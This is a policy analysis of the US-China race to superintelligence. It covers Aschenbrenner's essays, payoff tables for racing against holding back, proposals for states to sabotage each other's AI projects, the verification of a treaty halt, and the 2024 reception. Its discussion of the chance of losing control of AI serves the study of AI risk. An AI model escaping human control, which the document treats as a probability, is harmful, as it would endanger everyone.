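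Secrecy could also make the danger worse. Patel suggested that the United States should keep its alignment methods secret, because the Chinese Communist Party could use them to build obedient systems of its own. Aschenbrenner agreed, at least for a world in which the democracies work together. Rendall and colleagues instead favor joint research on safety, which they think might succeed even if other kinds of cooperation fail, and would make it more likely that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it. An uncontrolled Chinese system would endanger Americans too, so America gains from Chinese alignment research unless it fears an obedient Chinese superintelligence more than an uncontrolled one.

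### When is racing the better choice?

A simple game shows how much depends on the chance of losing control. Suppose the United States and China each choose once whether to race or hold back. For illustration, winning alone is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and a shared halt is worth 60 to each country. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50 on average. The first number in each cell is America's payoff.

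| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 60, 60 | 0, 100 |
| **US races** | 100, 0 | 50, 50 |

These payoffs leave out the danger from the AI itself, and they make a prisoner's dilemma. America does better by racing whatever China does, and so does China, though both would prefer a shared halt. Now suppose that any race carries some chance of losing control of the AI, which would cost both countries 100. America's average payoffs become:

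| Chance of losing control | China holds back: US races | China holds back: US holds back | China races: US races | China races: US holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| 10% | 80 | 60 | 35 | −10 |
| 20% | 60 | 60 | 20 | −20 |
| 30% | 40 | 60 | 5 | −30 |
| 50% | 0 | 60 | −25 | −50 |
| 100% | −100 | 60 | −100 | −100 |

Below 20 per cent, America should race whatever China does. Above that, it should hold back if it trusts China to do the same, and race otherwise. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman think it describes superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does. At 100 per cent, which is close to Bensinger's view, holding back is never worse than racing.

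The threshold depends heavily on how bad losing control would be. If it were no worse than defeat by China, America should race against a China that holds back as long as the chance of losing control was below 40 per cent. If it were ten times as bad as in the table, at −1,000, the threshold would fall below 4 per cent. Two people who agree on the odds can therefore still disagree about racing, if one considers human extinction much worse than Chinese rule and the other doesn't.

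Scher and colleagues collect estimates both above and below these thresholds. Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. None of these figures measures the risk of a race in particular.

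If China races, America does better to race too in every row except the last. That supports Aschenbrenner, but the table leaves out any danger added by a second competitor, and he thinks a close race adds a lot. If the chance of losing control were 10 per cent with one racer and more than 40 per cent with two in a close race, America would do better to hold back even while China raced. This assumes that China would slow down and take more care without a competitor, which it might not do if it feared that America would change its mind.

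How much America must trust China also depends on the risk of losing control of AI. If that risk is 30 per cent, America should hold back if it is more than about 64 per cent sure that China will too. If the risk is 50 per cent, the threshold falls to about 29 per cent. Katzke and Futerman use numbers that make cooperation look easier. They give each country 10 for a shared halt, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table swaps the last two, but their text requires this order.) On these numbers, a country should hold back if it is more than one-ninth sure that the other will. They are right that verification need not be perfect, but how reliable it must be depends on the value of mutual restraint, which nobody can measure.

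The two of them also give an example in which racing is rational. If building superintelligence gave the United States a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and holding back gave it a 20 per cent chance of facing a Chinese one, a government that considered the two outcomes equally bad would build it. But they argue that cooperation can lower the 20 per cent risk. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, likewise argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. Their paper is not entirely independent of Rendall and colleagues' paper, since Leonard Dung worked on both.

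### The loser's reason to attack

These payoffs leave out war, and Aschenbrenner admits that the prospect of a clear winner could start one. When the leader has superintelligence running on its cluster but hasn't yet built robots or new weapons, its data centres are nearly defenceless. A rival that expects to be at the leader's mercy within months has "an enormous incentive for first strike", he told Patel.

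The only protection Aschenbrenner offers is a threat of nuclear retaliation for an attack on a data centre. Patel asked whether this was the inverse of Eliezer Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky, Bensinger's colleague at MIRI, had argued in 2023 that countries enforcing a worldwide halt should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Aschenbrenner compared his threat to the one Eisenhower and Kennedy made to protect West Berlin. He thought it "kind of insane" that this had worked, and called the whole scheme terrible.

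Patel then asked why China would not invade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, or blow up a data centre in Arizona. Aschenbrenner accepted that both would be tempting. He said specialists already regard the late 2020s as the most dangerous years for Taiwan, because the American navy will be at a low point and China wants its forces to be ready by then. He forecasts AGI in the same years. He compared the situation to a Cold War with all the world's uranium in Berlin.

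The plan makes this problem worse because it requires the lead to be obvious. China won't accept the terms until it knows it is losing, but by then it will also know it has to act soon. The United States would have to make its offer early enough to prevent an attack but late enough for China to believe it can't catch up. Aschenbrenner doesn't say how to find that moment or whether it exists.

Katzke and Futerman list three ways the United States might avoid a war, and find fault with each:

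- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then it would not be racing, and America would have no reason to race.
- America might hide its progress. But the project would need huge buildings, a great deal of power and thousands of people.
- China might expect to win. But then the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety.

They also point out that theft is partly an alternative to war, because China can keep up without attacking if it can steal the results. If America locks its laboratories down completely, an attack becomes China's main remaining way to avoid defeat. Aschenbrenner's security programme therefore increases both America's lead and the danger of an attack. He could answer that China would become a close rival if it stole a copy of the model, which he considers more dangerous still.

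Suppose, with the illustrative payoffs, that a clear lead cuts the chance of losing control to 10 per cent, which makes winning alone worth 80, and that a war is as bad as losing control, at −100. The plan then beats a shared halt, worth 60, only if the chance of war is below about 11 per cent. It beats a close race with a 30 per cent chance of losing control, worth 5, if the chance of war is below about 42 per cent, even if the close race itself carries no risk of war. The case for his plan is much stronger if a shared halt is impossible, so his claims about breakout matter here too.

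Rendall and colleagues oppose the plan, but they give some reasons to doubt that it would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and China might take the same risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way.

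They also point out that AI capabilities are much harder to measure than stocks of missiles or aircraft. Tests of what a model can do are imprecise, and a country may not know that an enemy has broken into its computers. Two governments could each believe they were ahead or could still catch up, but the offer only works when both sides agree on who is winning. Barnett and Scher list measuring the American lead among the problems researchers still have to solve.

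Even if China lost the race, it would have to decide whether to trust the terms. Once America had superintelligence, nobody could force it to keep its promise to respect China. When Patel raised this, Aschenbrenner said that AI systems would help to enforce the deal, and they moved on. But someone would have to build those systems, and China would hardly trust American ones. Agreeing on a ratio of computing power would also be difficult. When discussing the Gulf states, Aschenbrenner thought an American advantage of three to one was too small, and a cap on China's computing power low enough to reassure Washington might look like surrender to Beijing.

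### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments should rely on this threat of attack. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No country tries to reach superintelligence alone, because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals might begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then go on to attack power plants or data centres. The three men thought something like this already existed, and that an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke sabotage.

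In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept much of Aschenbrenner's reasoning, including his belief that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence, but they disagree with him about how China would react as the United States pulled ahead. They warn, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control", which would amount to global Russian roulette.

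The scheme needs each side to be able to see and damage the other's projects. Barnett and Scher conclude that the laboratories must be secure enough to keep terrorists out, but open enough for foreign states to watch them and break in. Aschenbrenner's guarded, isolated site would remove that access, so a government can't fully follow both strategies.

Critics doubt that sabotage would work, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress has no agreed point at which a rival should attack. A rival that attacks too early starts a crisis over an ordinary commercial model, and one that waits may act after the intelligence explosion is over. Cyberattacks may also achieve little, because developers save copies of a model throughout its training and can resume from the last good one. Sabotage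 might still buy time to negotiate. Barnett and Scher ask whether countries could move from such threats to a verified agreement, which seems a better use of the scheme than making it permanent.

### Could anyone verify a halt?

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that two rivals could check on each other. They draw on research on arms control, where inspectors must see enough to catch cheating without learning military secrets. This is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and isn't used throughout the economy. They concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but argue that a project to build superintelligence would stand out because it would need the largest data centres.

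Aschenbrenner had already given Patel a reason to doubt this when they discussed clusters in the Gulf. He said it is hard to tell computers that train a model from computers that answer customers' questions. Reinforcement learning produces huge numbers of answers, which looks much like ordinary use, and a company can link separate clusters later. Companies relied much more on reinforcement learning by 2026 than when he spoke, so the objection is now stronger. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that training spread over several sites, or better algorithms, would make a treaty harder to check.

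Scher and colleagues try to solve this problem with much tighter limits. Under their draft agreement, a council led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor any above 10²². The ban's threshold is 8 to 40 times lower than Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4, and about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, or their equivalent together outside a monitored building.

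If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs half the time, a group of 16 would reach the monitoring limit in about two weeks and the banned level in about four years. An individual could therefore do modest research, but secretly training a powerful model would take many such groups working together.

The inspectors would first have to find the existing chips, through company records, power use, intelligence work and informers, and then track new ones from the few factories that make them. They would need constant physical access to the data centres until engineers could build reliable monitors into the chips. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and as a last resort the coalition would disrupt their projects.

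A cap on computation doesn't stop algorithms from improving, and at Aschenbrenner's rate they would make a training run of fixed size about thirty times as effective in three years. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, and uses interviews and whistleblower protection to catch offenders. This ban is the draft's weakest part, because Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people need to know a laboratory's most important methods, and a state could hide that many. It is unsettled whether they could achieve much without thousands of chips for experiments, and the answer also determines whether software alone can cause an intelligence explosion. If experiments are essential, inspectors who monitor the chips would also catch much of the forbidden research.

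People who distrust China can also fairly point to the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a vast secret programme to make them. But the convention had no inspections, so this example is a better argument against relying on promises than against verification. Scher and colleagues say they designed their draft for countries that don't trust each other. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two rational governments might need little enforcement, because neither would want to race if it believed the other had stopped. That seems too hopeful. Leaders change and miscalculate, and one who thinks the danger of losing control is 5 per cent may decide that breaking the agreement is worth the risk.

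Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the United States would give up its lead, everyone would lose some useful AI, and inspectors might learn secrets. They also say that the political will does not yet exist, and that waiting will make verification harder as chips spread. Rendall and colleagues doubt that any limit on hardware can last, because better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary computers. Even then, a treaty would allow years or decades of safety research, far more than the six months Aschenbrenner hopes to gain by racing.

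### Is China racing to AGI?

The plan assumes that China wants to get to AGI first, but Aschenbrenner mostly offers evidence that it could compete. He says China added as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole American grid has, and that it can now make fairly advanced chips. He infers its intentions from its interest in national power, and expects its leaders to "wake up" to AGI as Washington does.

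The Chinese government's published plans put more weight on using AI than on racing to build superintelligence. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and similar tools to reach more than 70 per cent use by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, and covers fields such as science, industry and public services. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. If Jeffrey Ding is right about how countries rise, achieving these ambitious aims might strengthen China more than a slightly better model would.

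Other evidence is less reassuring. In 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. DeepSeek's founder has said AGI is his company's aim, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the goal beyond AGI. American chief executives say similar things without speaking for their government, but the Chinese state has more power over its companies.

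Chinese spending doesn't suggest an all-out effort either. In February 2025 Alibaba promised about $53 billion for AI and cloud computing over three years, or about $18 billion a year, and later said it would spend more. The four biggest American spenders expect to invest an average of about $180 billion each in 2026, though not all of it on AI. But American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so their low spending could reflect a shortage of hardware rather than a lack of interest.

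Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, examined the claim that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance, and concluded that it was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him and agree that China is not obviously racing, "at any rate in public". They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and DeepSeek's decision to publish R1's weights supports this view. They also note that technology companies that would profit from a race do much of the lobbying for it, and compare this to earlier cases in which interested groups exaggerated a foreign threat.

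China could have a secret programme, since the United States kept the Manhattan Project secret from most Americans. But a very large cluster would be hard to hide from satellites, and critics who say that countries could verify a halt should be fairly confident that those countries would notice a secret programme. The public evidence to October 2026 fits a China that wants to be strong in AI without depending on America, but it doesn't show whether China's leaders share Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence.

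Gideon Futerman, co-author of *The Manhattan Trap*, argued in *Against Aschenbrenner* in July 2024 that Aschenbrenner's essay series was not the neutral forecast it was presented as. He drew on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why governments had so often failed to remove threats to all of humanity. Sears found that leaders tended to respond to such threats with deterrence and military strength, as matters of national defence, instead of treating them as a common danger that called for mutual restraint. Futerman thought Aschenbrenner was encouraging the same mistake and making the race he described more likely.

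Aschenbrenner partly recognised this risk. He told Patel that he probably would not have spoken publicly if the laboratories were already secure, because he did not want to "wake up the CCP more". He thought Chinese spies could take so much so easily that staying quiet protected very little. Whatever its effect in Beijing, an American campaign to win gives Chinese officials a reason to expect the United States will not hold back. In the trust dilemma, that expectation is enough to make them race, even if they would prefer a halt.

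## How did the interview and the essays spread in 2024, and how were they received?

American officials were describing AI as a contest with China years before Aschenbrenner published his essays, and academics had already asked what a Manhattan Project for AGI would involve. A politician who wanted to win the AI race in late 2024 could have got the idea from many people, so similar wording is weak evidence of Aschenbrenner's influence. A citation, a public recommendation, testimony or a meeting would be better evidence.

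### The race before 2024

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the country leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set a goal of leading the field by 2030. *Killer Apps* (2019), an article from CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, reported that more than a dozen governments had announced AI programmes by April 2019. It argued that people who spoke of an AI arms race had misjudged the danger and were adding to it.

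Two Cambridge researchers had objected to such talk even earlier. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of a real race, in which developers might neglect safety and countries might come closer to war, and the risks of the race story by itself. They also suggested other ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation. They wrote the paper in November 2017, and it shared the best-paper prize at a conference on AI and ethics a few months later. Ó hÉigeartaigh later blamed "US-associated actors" for the claim that China was racing to superintelligence.

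By 2021 the race had official backing in Washington. Congress had set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Eric Schmidt as chair and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, as vice chair. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with China, which they considered an equal in many areas of AI and a leader in some. They also called it a competition of values, citing China's use of AI for repression and surveillance. They asked for $40 billion for research and development as a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

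Much of Aschenbrenner's language about democracies and dictators was therefore in an official report three years before he used it. But Schmidt and Work were concerned with AI that soldiers, spies and companies could use, and their letter contains no forecast of AGI. (Wanting to win also doesn't commit anyone to Aschenbrenner's project. Schmidt was one of the three men who warned in 2025 that an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke sabotage.)

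The Manhattan Project comparison was not new either. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could tell when a huge government effort could achieve AGI. They measured such an effort by the peak cost of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as a share of GDP, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in 2020. Aschenbrenner used the same measure four years later.

Such money helps only once researchers have divided a problem into parts that many teams can work on at once. In 1932 no budget could have produced an atomic bomb within three years, because physicists didn't know what to build until later, though they did by 1942. Levin and Maas called the stage when money can help a "runway", and thought AI had probably not reached it in 2020. Their best evidence was that no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies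 each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and could easily have afforded it.

Levin and Maas also predicted that governments might change their behaviour suddenly. While AGI seems remote, a country gains little by breaking an agreement on AI, so cooperation is easy. Once its leaders believe they could sprint to AGI, breaking the agreement might bring lasting dominance. Aschenbrenner was in effect telling Washington that such a sprint was now possible. Levin and Maas were wrong to expect that private companies could not afford it, since companies have paid for the giant clusters themselves.

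The United States had already tried something similar. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, pursuing what Levin and Maas say would now be called AGI. The agency misjudged how close it was to that goal. The programme was partly a response to competition from Japan's Fifth Generation computer project.

### From San Francisco to Ivanka Trump

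There seems to be no reliable public count of how many people read the series or heard the interview. Fortune (2025) describes the essays as a manifesto that went viral and names Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka as one of their readers.

People in and around the AI laboratories responded first. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who wrote about Aschenbrenner's firing, published three long posts in June. One consisted mainly of quotations from the series, another went through the interview almost minute by minute, and the last gave his objections and other people's reactions. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote on his blog that the series was one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read.

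Aaronson, who had known Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, and Patel both called him a friend. Their enthusiasm shows that the argument sounded credible to people who knew the laboratories. It is weaker evidence of how the series struck anyone else, because both already knew Aschenbrenner and took the possibility of AGI seriously.

Axios summarised the essays in ten takeaways for readers who follow politics and business. Most are about trend lines, the pace of progress and how much money companies would make. One is a warning about leaks to the Chinese Communist Party, and another is that superintelligence is America's most important defence project. The list covers Aschenbrenner's reasons for hurrying, but it leaves out the difficulty of controlling superintelligence, which he thought made hurrying dangerous and to which he had devoted a whole essay.

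Axios ended its summary with a "reality check". It said that Aschenbrenner was an AI investor and so had a stake in the subject, and that most experts did not expect the language models of the time to develop into AGI. It added that those experts still saw great value in AI well short of AGI.

In September 2024 Ivanka Trump recommended the series on X as excellent and important. Of the political responses that year, hers has the clearest connection to Aschenbrenner, because she named him and linked to his work. It is unclear whether her post influenced her father, Donald Trump, who had already told the YouTuber Logan Paul in a June interview that America needed to stay ahead of China in AI and would need far more electricity to do it. He might have got these ideas from any of the technology executives and investors he was meeting at the time.

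### What the interview added

On the podcast, Aschenbrenner accused OpenAI of firing him for warning about spies, a story the essays had not given reporters. It was much easier to write about than the essays' charts of effective compute. Transformer covered his account straight away, and The New York Times returned to it in July.

The interview also tested the argument in a way the essays did not, because Patel, not Aschenbrenner, chose the objections. Patel got him to make several admissions that weaken his case, such as how little he knew about China's leaders. Over the full interview, Aschenbrenner sounds less certain than he does in the essays.

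But the podcast gave its audience less help than the essays did in judging whether AGI was near. Patel and Aschenbrenner spent less than a tenth of the conversation on why it might arrive by 2027, and much longer on what governments should do with it. Almost a quarter of the pages in the series are about why it might arrive by then. Mowshowitz also noticed how little of the interview covered this, and organised his post on it around the assumption that the technical forecast was right.

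Discussion also spread one piece of hearsay more widely than it deserved, an alleged plan for OpenAI to start a bidding war between Washington, Beijing and Moscow. Mowshowitz compared the plan to a Bond villain's plot. He cautioned that people sometimes suggest ideas they don't mean to act on, but said he had heard no denial.

### Early doubts about tone and method

In his introduction, Aschenbrenner wondered whether he and the others with situational awareness would be remembered like Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller, or as an odd footnote in history. This tone was easy to mock, but it made the essays memorable. It also meant that any disagreement could be explained as the critic's lack of situational awareness.

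Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about language models, objected to the best-known chart in the series. One of its two vertical scales shows effective compute, which researchers can estimate, and the other rates models in human terms, from a preschooler to an automated AI researcher. Marcus argued that the second scale made no sense and assumed the conclusion. He also denied that GPT-4 was equivalent to a clever high-school student.

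The objection is valid for the chart. Aschenbrenner chose where to put the human labels, so they could be in the wrong places even if effective compute rose in a straight line. He had test scores to support the labels for existing models, but the top label, for 2027, is the forecast itself. The chart therefore illustrates his argument without adding evidence for it.

The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder released a sceptical video the same month. She agreed that AI would eventually surpass people, but thought Aschenbrenner had badly underestimated two limits, energy and data. She argued that once AI systems had used up human-written text, they would have to collect new information from the world, and that the robots and power plants needed for this would take a long time to build. Her point about energy has held up better than her point about data, because AI laboratories have found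 a partial way around the shortage of text.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had rejected the premise a few weeks before the essays came out. Jan Leike had resigned from OpenAI and warned that the world urgently needed to learn how to control AI smarter than people. LeCun replied that nobody yet had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. If he was right, the US and China could not reach AGI with current methods.

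Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who is himself concerned about AI, raised a narrower objection. He argued on X that Aschenbrenner had overestimated how fast algorithms were improving, and that the true rate would not produce an intelligence explosion. This objection mattered more to the argument than the quarrel about tone, because the value of a short lead depends on that explosion. RAND's later estimate of the past rate is close to Aschenbrenner's, but a steady past rate doesn't show that progress would speed up once AI did the research.

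### People who feared AI already

Some of the most divided reactions came from people who had spent years warning about superintelligence. Aschenbrenner brought a wide readership to their view that it was near and that the laboratories were careless, but he recommended that America build it first.

Mowshowitz thanked Aschenbrenner for stating unpopular views at personal cost, and thought he was right about many things that the laboratories had got wrong, especially security. But he considered Aschenbrenner so dangerously optimistic about controlling superintelligence that some of his proposals might make matters worse. He thought that if cooperation with China failed, American unwillingness was the more likely reason. He also doubted that the government would respond in time, since in 2020 it had reacted to Covid only after people had begun shutting things down themselves.

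Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, accepted many of the observations in the series but worried that publishing them together might convince officials that two powers must race, and that officials might make this true by acting on it. Others who shared his worry thought that if the security establishment first heard of superintelligence as a prize that one country wins and the other loses, it would be hard to persuade it later that both might lose. Rob Bensinger and Gideon Futerman, whose objections to the strategy itself were discussed above, had similar concerns.

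In November, when a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, some effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good) asked whether they were partly to blame. Aschenbrenner had worked for a foundation close to the movement, and some of his mentors had been members. One answer was that he had written the chapter on China himself, against the prevailing opinion in the movement, which opposed anything likely to cause a war between great powers.

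A harsher criticism applied to the whole AI safety movement. It had spent years telling people that superintelligence was near and would be immensely powerful, so it should have expected some of them to take this as a reason to pursue it. Many of its policy specialists had also supported the American export controls on advanced chips, which began in October 2022 and already treated China as an adversary. The defence is that silence would hardly have hidden the power of AI for long, because companies were demonstrating it publicly. That seems right, but it does not excuse the support for export controls if the supporters wanted to prevent a race.

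### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has advised Congress on the dangers of trade with China since 2000. On 19 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election, it published its *2024 Report to Congress*, which made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report.

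The Commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also asked for the defense secretary to give the goods these companies need a "DX rating", the highest priority in defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. Martina and Tong (2024) noted in the Reuters report *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that the Commission gave no specific investment strategies.

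The proposal resembles what Aschenbrenner had called The Project, but only in part:

| | Aschenbrenner's project | The Commission's AGI recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| When | By 2027 or 2028 | No date |
| Form | Probably a joint venture that merges the leading laboratories | Long contracts with several kinds of company |
| Protection against theft | Essential, and needed first | Not mentioned |
| Controlling the AI | The reason for wanting a long lead | Not mentioned |
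| Allies | Democracies share control and benefits | Not mentioned |
| China, once America leads | An offer to share benefits in return for limits | Not mentioned |

The Commission also defined its goal loosely. It described AGI as at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, and in the same sentence as better than "the sharpest human minds at every task". Aschenbrenner calls the second standard superintelligence, and his argument depends on what happens between AGI and superintelligence. A programme might meet the lower standard years before the higher one.

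The journalist Garrison Lovely attacked the report on the day it came out, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the defence software company Palantir, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the report's 793 pages for evidence of this and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the recommendation itself. He also found mistakes that a technical reader should have caught, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a description of OpenAI as a model.

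The Commission's own chapter on AI, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, supports him. It reports that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, that the United States and its partners had the advantage in advanced chips, and that China was having "mixed success". The chapter warns that China was working hard to catch up, which is a reason to protect the lead, but it does not say that China had set out to build AGI.

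Lovely compared this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Better intelligence showed that it had four, while the United States had dozens. The comparison fairly reflects the quality of the evidence in 2024, but satellites can't reveal a government's intentions the way they could reveal missiles on launch pads.

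Lovely's evidence for the opposite view was weaker than his criticism of the Commission. He relied partly on China's 2017 AI plan, which aimed for an industry worth one trillion yuan by 2030. He argued that this was ordinary industrial ambition, since analysts already expected the Chinese AI market to reach a similar size. But a 2017 plan shows little about what Chinese leaders wanted after ChatGPT's release.

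In a reply that Obsolete printed below the article, the pseudonymous writer Gwern summarised a 2024 account by the physicist Steve Hsu of his meetings with investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. According to Gwern, Hsu found no Chinese Manhattan Project, but he did find people who were quietly confident that China could copy any important breakthrough within a few years and then make more money from it than the Americans. This is one visitor's impression, but Hsu had long argued that China was about to overtake the West in science, so he had no obvious reason to play down its ambitions.

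The following February, the commissioner Michael Kuiken gave Axios (2025) his own reason for the project, which did not depend on evidence that China was racing. He said he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress might surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. DeepSeek had just surprised many people, so he had a point. But this rule could apply to any rival in any technology, and it makes the case for spending stronger the less the agencies know.

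Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. He did not address the possibility that the system would obey neither, which was the danger that most worried Aschenbrenner's critics.

### Did the Commission get the idea from him?

The essays could have influenced the Commission's report, which was updated until 11 October 2024, four months after they appeared. But the report's chapter on AI drew on a hearing in February, before the essays were published. Helberg co-chaired the hearing, where a researcher from CSET described investment in Chinese AI, the main institutions behind it and how Beijing regulated it. The proposal for an AGI programme seems to have come from Kuiken, who told Axios that he "put this idea on the table".

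He did not mention Aschenbrenner in that interview. He compared the project to the space race, the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project, and said all three had worked through contracts with industry. Aschenbrenner made similar comparisons, but so had Levin and Maas in 2020, and American politicians cite Apollo and the Manhattan Project whenever they want a large programme. The omissions in the table are also evidence against close copying. Someone working from the essays would probably have kept the demand for better security at the laboratories, which was cheap, popular with China hawks and central to Aschenbrenner's case.

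Still, the recommendation is much more specific than the older talk of winning in AI, because it names AGI, which few officials did before 2024, and calls for a government programme to develop it first. Aschenbrenner had made that combination famous a few months earlier. It is plausible that some commissioners had read him or talked to people who had, but the public record shows only that similar views appeared at the same time.

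### Altman and Amodei

The heads of the two companies closest to Aschenbrenner's subject also wrote about democracies and AI in 2024. In a July Washington Post article called "Who will control the future of AI?", Sam Altman argued that either America and its allies or authoritarian states would lead AI, with no third option. He called for better protection of model weights, much more investment in data centres and power, rules on exporting chips and AI, and an international body to set standards.

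Aschenbrenner says he pressed OpenAI to protect its model weights before it fired him. His essays may have influenced Altman, but the influence could as easily have run from OpenAI to Aschenbrenner, who had spent about a year there and drew on what people in the laboratories were saying. Altman supported his case with Putin's remark about ruling the world and China's target for 2030, both from 2017. He also runs a company that would benefit from public help with data centres, so he had reason to make the case without the essays.

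Altman's September essay, "The Intelligence Age", has less in common with the series. He wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", which could easily mean the 2030s. He warned that a shortage of computing power could make AI something that wars are fought over, but he did not present progress as a contest with China.

Dario Amodei proposed a strategy much closer to Aschenbrenner's in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". The essay is mostly about the good that AI could do, but one section proposes what he calls an entente, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, deny them to its adversaries, and use AI to gain a clear military advantage, even a temporary one. The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to a widening group of countries, until its rivals found it better to accept the same terms than to keep competing.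 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, as Aschenbrenner had done on the podcast, but he credits the strategy to a forthcoming RAND paper rather than to Aschenbrenner. Both men may have learned of the strategy from the same small circle of people who think about AI and security. Max Tegmark replied to Amodei that same month with an essay arguing against a race won by a coalition of democracies.

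Altman and Amodei still mattered to the reception of *Situational Awareness*, whether or not they had read it. In June, a reader could dismiss the race to superintelligence as the view of a 22-year-old whom OpenAI had fired. By the end of October, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had both published versions of the argument that democracies and dictatorships were competing over AI. Each had a commercial reason to do so, since a government that believed this would be more likely to help their companies build.

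### Where the influence is on the record

Aschenbrenner's influence is easiest to document among people who wrote directly about his ideas, many of whom disagreed with him. Barnett and Scher oppose an American national project, but they based their description of one on the stories told by Aschenbrenner and Amodei. They complained that earlier accounts of such scenarios were often vague, so they had to fill in steps themselves and might have misrepresented the original writers.

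The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, published a more sympathetic account of his argument in 2025. It conceded that he might well be wrong about AGI but argued that an unlikely danger can still deserve attention. That is a good reason to read him but a weaker one to adopt his remedy, because the same reasoning applies to the risk that an American programme would provoke a war or lose control of its own systems, which some of his critics don't consider unlikely.

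## Has US policy since 2025 followed the race framing?

Since 2025 American officials have described AI much as Aschenbrenner did, as a race the United States has to win. They have also helped companies build data centres and power stations faster, as he wanted. But by early December 2026 the government had not merged the AI laboratories, required them to protect their model weights against foreign states, or formed an alliance of democracies to build superintelligence. It had also made it easier for China to buy American chips.

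### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In the foreword, President Trump wrote that America's competitors were racing to exploit AI and that the country needed "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, described the plan's aim as supremacy in a race with China.

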